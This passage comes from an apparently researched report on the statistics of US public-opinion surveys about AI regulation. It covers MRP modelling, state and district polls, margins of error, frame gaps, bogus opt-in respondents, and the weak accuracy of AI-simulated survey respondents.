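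Annenberg's figures on expected impact are closer to Monmouth's result than to the 48% who expected more good than harm in Elsey and Moss's estimates. Annenberg also used a five-step scale and did not mention machines that think for themselves, so a longer scale doesn't necessarily produce optimism. Annenberg's figures don't prove that Monmouth was right in 2023, because opinion may have worsened since. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in their daily lives. None of these surveys repeats a question from April 2023, so they can't show how support for a pause or an FDA-like agency has changed.

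### State and district polls

Since Rethink Priorities has published no state estimates, figures for states come from other organisations. These use direct sampling, which means interviewing enough people in each place to report that place's own answers. For a simple random sample and a percentage near 50%, the margin of error is

```
margin = 1.96 × sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

n = 300:   5.7 points
n = 600:   4.0 points
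```

The margin for the difference between two places is about 1.4 times as large, or 8 points with 300 respondents in each.

The Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), run jointly by several universities, has the widest coverage. It surveyed nearly 21,000 adults online between April and June 2025, about 420 per state on average. The Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) reports that in every state, more people worried about too little federal regulation of AI than about too much, though over a third of Americans were unsure. Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that concern about too little regulation was strongest in Missouri and Washington, and concern about government overreach in New York and Tennessee.

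The agreement across all 50 states is convincing, but the ranking of the states is much less convincing. Even if opinion were evenly split and identical in every state, samples of 420 per state would put the highest and lowest states about 11 points apart on average.

For *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 11 states and 28 congressional districts with competitive races. It used opt-in panels to survey 600 to 2,016 people per state and 400 to 592 per district. It weighted each sample by age, race, ethnicity, gender, education, income, marital status and home ownership, and checked its party balance against outside benchmarks. It asked the AI questions in May and June 2026.

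| Proposal | Support across the 39 places | National support |
|---|---|---|
| New federal agency for AI | 75–83% | 80% |
| Government test for new AI that makes critical decisions | 71–85% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 58–77% | 74% |
| International treaty on large-scale AI | 70–84% | 77% |

The programme picked proposals that had won support from both parties in earlier national surveys, so high support was expected. The questions also explained what the proposals were meant to achieve and gave no arguments against them. Some of the differences between places may be noise. Support for the agency had a spread of 8 points across the 39 places, which is about what chance would produce with samples of this size even if support were the same everywhere. The 19-point spread on audits is too wide to be explained by chance alone, so places probably do differ in their support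 for audits.

Weighting makes the real margins of error larger than those from the simple formula. The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a margin of 4.6 points for its 600 Ohio respondents, compared with 4.0 from the formula. The larger margin is about what 470 unweighted respondents would give. Ohio matched the national figures within a few points on every AI question except audits, which 67% supported in Ohio and 74% nationally.

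*New Polling* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, uses smaller samples. The institute campaigns for public oversight of AI, and its sister organisation lobbies for AI policy. It polled 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts in January 2026, and polled 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. It weighted both samples by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents passed attention checks. In both polls 81% preferred "guardrails" on AI, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. In the states, 55% were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its potential growth.

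The House poll's stated margin of 2.4 points applies to the ten districts combined. Detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show 248 to 300 respondents per district, so the margin for each district is about 6 points even before weighting. The Republican and Democratic groups within a district had only 61 to 111 respondents each, and a group of 61 has a margin of nearly 13 points.

### What MRP could add

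Partial pooling could make estimates like these more precise, but the gain depends on how much states really differ. If their true opinions vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier example, the data from a state with 300 respondents would get a weight of 0.75, and the state's margin of error would shrink from 5.7 points to about 4.9. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, the weight would fall to about 0.32 and the margin to 3.2. MRP would help Elsey and Moss's survey more, because it had only 48 respondents in an average state. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin there would fall from 14 points to about 8, which is still too wide to rank most states.

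These smaller margins are correct only if the model is correct. The analyst has to assume that states differ from the model's predictions in a regular way, with few states holding unusual opinions for local reasons. The model also has to include state characteristics that are related to views on AI. Past presidential vote is the usual choice, but it may not help much, because the CHIP50 researchers found that opinion on regulating AI did not follow the familiar divide between Republican and Democratic states.

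MRP could also produce estimates for the states that the Program for Public Consultation did not survey. With no answers from those states, the estimates would be accurate only if people there think like people of the same age, education and party in the competitive places that the program did survey.

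## When can MRP estimates of AI opinion mislead?

The assumption that people with similar characteristics think alike matters for national estimates too, because most people in any cell never took the survey.

### Selection within cells

In an invented example, a survey asks whether AI will do more good than harm, and panel members are 8 points more optimistic than the population at each level of education.

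| | Share of population | Share of sample | Optimists in population | Optimists in panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 35% | 60% | 50% | 58% |
| Non-graduates | 65% | 40% | 40% | 48% |

```
raw sample:        0.60 × 58% + 0.40 × 48% = 54.0%
poststratified:    0.35 × 58% + 0.65 × 48% = 51.5%
true value:        0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 40% = 43.5%
```

Poststratification removes the 2.5 points of error that came from having too many graduates in the sample. The other 8 points remain, and they make a minority look like a majority. The multilevel model can't remove them, because the analyst fits it to the same answers.

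Election polls have had errors of this kind. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from the weeks after the 2024 presidential election. Among respondents who passed automated quality checks, Kamala Harris led Donald Trump by 6 points, even after weighting by age, sex, education, race and region, whereas Trump finished about 2 points ahead in the election. The people who answered honestly were apparently more Democratic than others with the same demographics. Elsey and Moss could reduce this imbalance by including party in their model, but they had no similar measure of how people feel about technology.

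To check whether internet use affected its MRP estimates, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to its April 2023 survey how often they went online, then re-estimated the results with survey weights that adjusted for internet use. The new figures differed little, if at all, from the MRP estimates. Where infrequent users differed from frequent ones, they tended to be more concerned about AI, so a sample with too many frequent users would be more likely to understate concern than to exaggerate it.

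The survey could not include people who never go online, a group that Pew put at about 7% of US adults in 2021. But a group that small can't change the results much. Suppose that 51% of everybody else supports a pause. National support would be 54% if everyone in the offline group also supported it and 47% if none of them did. Support could fall below a majority, but supporters would still clearly outnumber opponents.

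A bigger worry is the much larger group of people who use the internet every day but would never join a survey panel. Comparing the weighted estimates with the MRP estimates provides little information about these people, because both sets came from the same Prolific members. If those members like AI more than other people who are online just as often, both sets would be wrong by similar amounts and would still agree.

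### What the census does not record

The census records neither party nor attitudes to technology, and statistical agencies often withhold detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy. Marbach describes the usual ways to fill these gaps in the frame. One is imputation, which Elsey and Moss used for party. Another is to build a "synthetic joint distribution" from separate totals. The simplest version treats the characteristics as unrelated, so a state with 40% graduates and 50% Democrats would have 20% Democratic graduates. A more careful version starts from the pattern in a survey and adjusts it to match the totals (raking). Imputation and raking usually rely on a national survey, so they assume that the characteristics are related in the same way in every state.

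Marbach proposes calculating the whole range of estimates that the known totals allow. Take the same state and let x be the unknown share of adults who are Democratic graduates. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of Democratic graduates support some policy, along with 55% of other Democrats, 40% of other graduates and 50% of everyone else. Then

```
support = 0.70x + 0.55(0.50 − x) + 0.40(0.40 − x) + 0.50(0.10 + x)
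        = 0.485 + 0.25x
```

Given the totals, x can be anything from 0 to 0.40, so support lies between 48.5% and 58.5%. Treating party and education as unrelated would give 53.5% and hide that range. The result depends on x only because graduates are more supportive than non-graduates among Democrats and less supportive among everyone else. If the gap between graduates and non-graduates were the same number of points in both groups, x would cancel out.

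When there are many cells, Marbach finds the two ends of the range by linear programming, a standard way to maximise or minimise a sum under fixed constraints. In a test on four Swiss referendums, the ranges for the cantons averaged 1.6 points wide when the model gave party the same effect in every group, and 4.6 points when the effect could differ by sex, education and age. In three of the four referendums, even the least accurate estimates within the ranges had a smaller average squared error than MRP without party in the frame.

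This is fairly reassuring about Rethink Priorities' national figures. Elsey and Moss's model also assumed party had the same effect in every group, so mistakes about which kinds of people are Democrats should matter little if the overall party shares are right. Modest errors in those shares wouldn't matter much either. If Democrats were 15 points keener on regulation than everyone else and the frame overstated their share by 3 points, the estimate would be less than half a point too high. Marbach points out that researchers usually treat a constructed frame as exact, which makes their intervals too narrow. That problem is probably small for national estimates, but it could be serious for estimates such as Republican opinion in each state.

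Internet use can in principle be included in MRP as well as in weights, contrary to what Rethink Priorities says. Elsey and Moss had to impute party, and they could have imputed internet use in the same way from any survey that recorded it alongside age, education and the other characteristics. Weighting is still more practical for a quick check, because it needs only the national totals, and imputing a second characteristic would have added another set of assumptions.

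Researchers could adjust for attitudes to technology in a similar way. An opt-in survey could include a question from a random-sample poll, such as Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI, and researchers could then adjust the sample to match Pew's national result. This would address selection within cells more directly than adjusting for internet use does, provided that members of both panels understand and answer the question in the same way.

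### Weak predictors of state opinion

Partial pooling makes states with few respondents look more alike than they are. Elsey and Moss's survey had 48 respondents in an average state. If true opinion varies between states with a standard deviation of 5 points, the simplified formula gives such a state's own data a weight of 0.32, so two states with a true difference of 10 points would appear, on average, to differ by about 3. National estimates are affected much less because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

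A good state-level predictor restores much of the lost detail. Let R² be the share of the true variation between states that past vote explains, and r the correlation between the estimates and true state opinion. If every state has 48 respondents and the analyst knows the variances and the slope, then

```
r² = R² + (1 − R²) × w
w  = 48 / (48 + 0.25 / ((1 − R²) × 0.0025))
```

| Variation explained by past vote | Correlation with true opinion | Pairs of states in the right order |
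|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.82 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.61 | 71% |

With a weak predictor, a ranking of states from a survey of this size puts more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order, compared with half for guessing.

The best-known tests of state estimates used subjects with good predictors. Lax and Phillips studied gay rights and presidential voting, where a state's politics and religion are good predictors of opinion. Phillips and Lax concluded in *How do we estimate public opinion in the states?* that a single large national survey can be enough, and their evidence included samples of about 1,400 people. In a later review, Caughey and Warshaw (2019) agreed that MRP performs well with a few thousand respondents and predicts opinion better than splitting a survey by state.

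The political scientists Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton were less optimistic. In 2013 they tested MRP on a wider range of questions and found that its accuracy varied substantially between questions. Lax and Phillips replied in *Mister P* (2013) that the "true" state opinions in such tests are themselves survey averages with sampling error, which makes the correlations look too low. They are right, and the effect can be noticeable. If the benchmark had 300 respondents per state and the standard deviation were again 5 points, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.69. But knowing that the benchmark is noisy doesn't help a researcher identify which questions MRP handles well. In a response that *Being Careful with Multilevel Regression with Poststratification* reproduces, Buttice and Highton asked how much confidence anyone should have in state estimates from one survey of 1,500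 or even 3,000 people. They wrote that only two other published studies had tested samples like these. Elsey and Moss's survey falls within that range.

A more recent test gives reason for caution about estimates for small areas, even on a well-studied subject. Marbach compared estimates of support for same-sex marriage with referendum results in 174 state senate districts. The mean squared error was 0.013, or a typical error of about 11 percentage points. Some of that may be because referendum voters differ from survey respondents, and districts are harder to estimate than states. Marbach also found that an earlier analysis of the same districts had reported a smaller error because its code gave each age group the effect of the next younger one. Correcting the mistake removed the apparent benefit of adding age to the frame.

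Past vote is probably a weaker guide to opinion on AI, because there was no clear party divide over a pause in 2023 or in CHIP50's state results on regulation. It may be a better guide now, since Democrats were more worried than Republicans by 2025. Researchers could test MRP directly by drawing samples of about 2,400 people from CHIP50's nearly 21,000 respondents, running MRP on each, and comparing the estimates with the state averages from the full sample.

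One extension of MRP, Gao and colleagues' structured priors, replaces the assumption that all age groups vary around one average with the assumption that neighbouring age groups resemble each other. If support for an AI pause rises steadily with age, the estimate for a thinly sampled group of people over 75 then draws mainly on data from people slightly younger instead of from everyone. In their simulations, this generally reduced both bias and random error.

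Goplerud and Auslen (2025), in *Multivariate MRP*, model several questions at once by treating each combination of answers as a separate outcome. Three party options and a yes-or-no question about a pause would make six outcomes, such as "Democrat, yes". The analyst can then estimate opinion among each state's Democrats without having party in the frame. In Goplerud and Auslen's tests, this performed about as well as existing methods, and adding earlier levels of party identification improved the estimates considerably. The analyst could also estimate how many people in each state both worry about AI and support a pause. However, if party is only an outcome, poststratifying to the frame no longer corrects a sample that has too many Democrats for its demographics.

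Calibration adjusts a model's estimates to match known totals. If a survey asks how people voted and the model overstates the Democratic share in Ohio, the analyst can shift the Ohio predictions until they match the official result. AI opinion has no official results to match, because no election has measured each state's support for an AI pause or a federal AI agency. Calibrating to past votes would improve estimates of AI opinion only to the extent that errors in the vote estimates are correlated with errors in the AI estimates.

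### Unformed opinions and bogus respondents

MRP can only average the answers people gave, even with a perfect frame and model. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that AI was complicated and new to most respondents, so its questions might produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. MRP treats these answers like any others. An estimate of 51% support for a pause therefore measures how adults would answer that question, but gives little evidence of how many would hold the same view a week later or after hearing more arguments. Asking the same people twice, or letting them explain their answers, would help more than a better adjustment.

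Some respondents don't try to answer truthfully. Mercer's survey is especially relevant here because CloudResearch, which also recruited for Pulse, supplied the sample a few months after the first Pulse wave. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had invented. 18% failed at least one trap question, and nearly half failed CloudResearch's own screening, which Pew had set to record failures instead of turning people away.

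| Measure of poor data | No screening | After trap questions | After automated screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| Average effect of listing an answer first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| Irrelevant, meaningless or apparently AI-written comments | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Screening helps but does not remove the problem. Rethink Priorities used similar checks in Pulse. Its 2023 samples came from Prolific, so Mercer's rates don't apply to them directly, but those rates do give a sense of scale. If 7% of the April respondents had said yes to everything, about 68% of the others would have favoured an FDA-like agency, instead of 70%. That would explain only a small part of the 15-point gap with Monmouth's poll.

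Subgroup estimates are more vulnerable to bogus respondents, who disproportionately claim to be under 30 or Hispanic. Before screening, 13% of supposedly Hispanic respondents said yes to at least 10 of the 15 questions. MRP would attribute the bogus answers to real young or Hispanic adults, and would give them extra influence if the sample had too few people from those groups. Questions that ask how far people agree with a statement are the most vulnerable. In Pulse, the positive correlation between agreeing that AI is dangerous and agreeing that ethical problems matter more could partly reflect people who agree with everything, although the heavy screening should have limited this.

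Stricter checks can backfire. Pew also tried keeping only respondents it could match to a national voter database, and the share who said yes to at least 10 questions rose from 7% to 12%. Many genuine respondents had refused to give their name and address, while some bogus ones gave details that matched. Accurate headline results can also mislead. Without screening, the survey showed Harris and Trump tied. This was closer to the real outcome than the screened result, because bogus respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump offset the surplus of genuine Harris voters.

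Only about 1% of the written comments looked AI-generated, but Mercer notes that subtler ones may have been missed. The survey also dates from November 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since. The incentive to cheat is much stronger on opt-in panels. Pew Research Center calculated in May 2026 that someone running five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 each, could earn $30,000 a month. The same person could make about $22 on Pew's panel, which people cannot sign up for and which sends members fewer than two surveys a month on average.

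Some researchers now use AI to simulate survey respondents. This is easy to confuse with MRP because both produce predictions for people whom nobody interviewed, but MRP bases them on human answers to the same question in the same survey, while simulation uses a language model's answers when given a description of a person. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly in a Pew test, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The companion chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that the simulated surveys exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal, whereas MRP's partial pooling tends to make groups look too similar. More detailed information about individuals may not solve this. *Digital Twins are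 Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real people with simulated versions of them on 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of only about 0.2.
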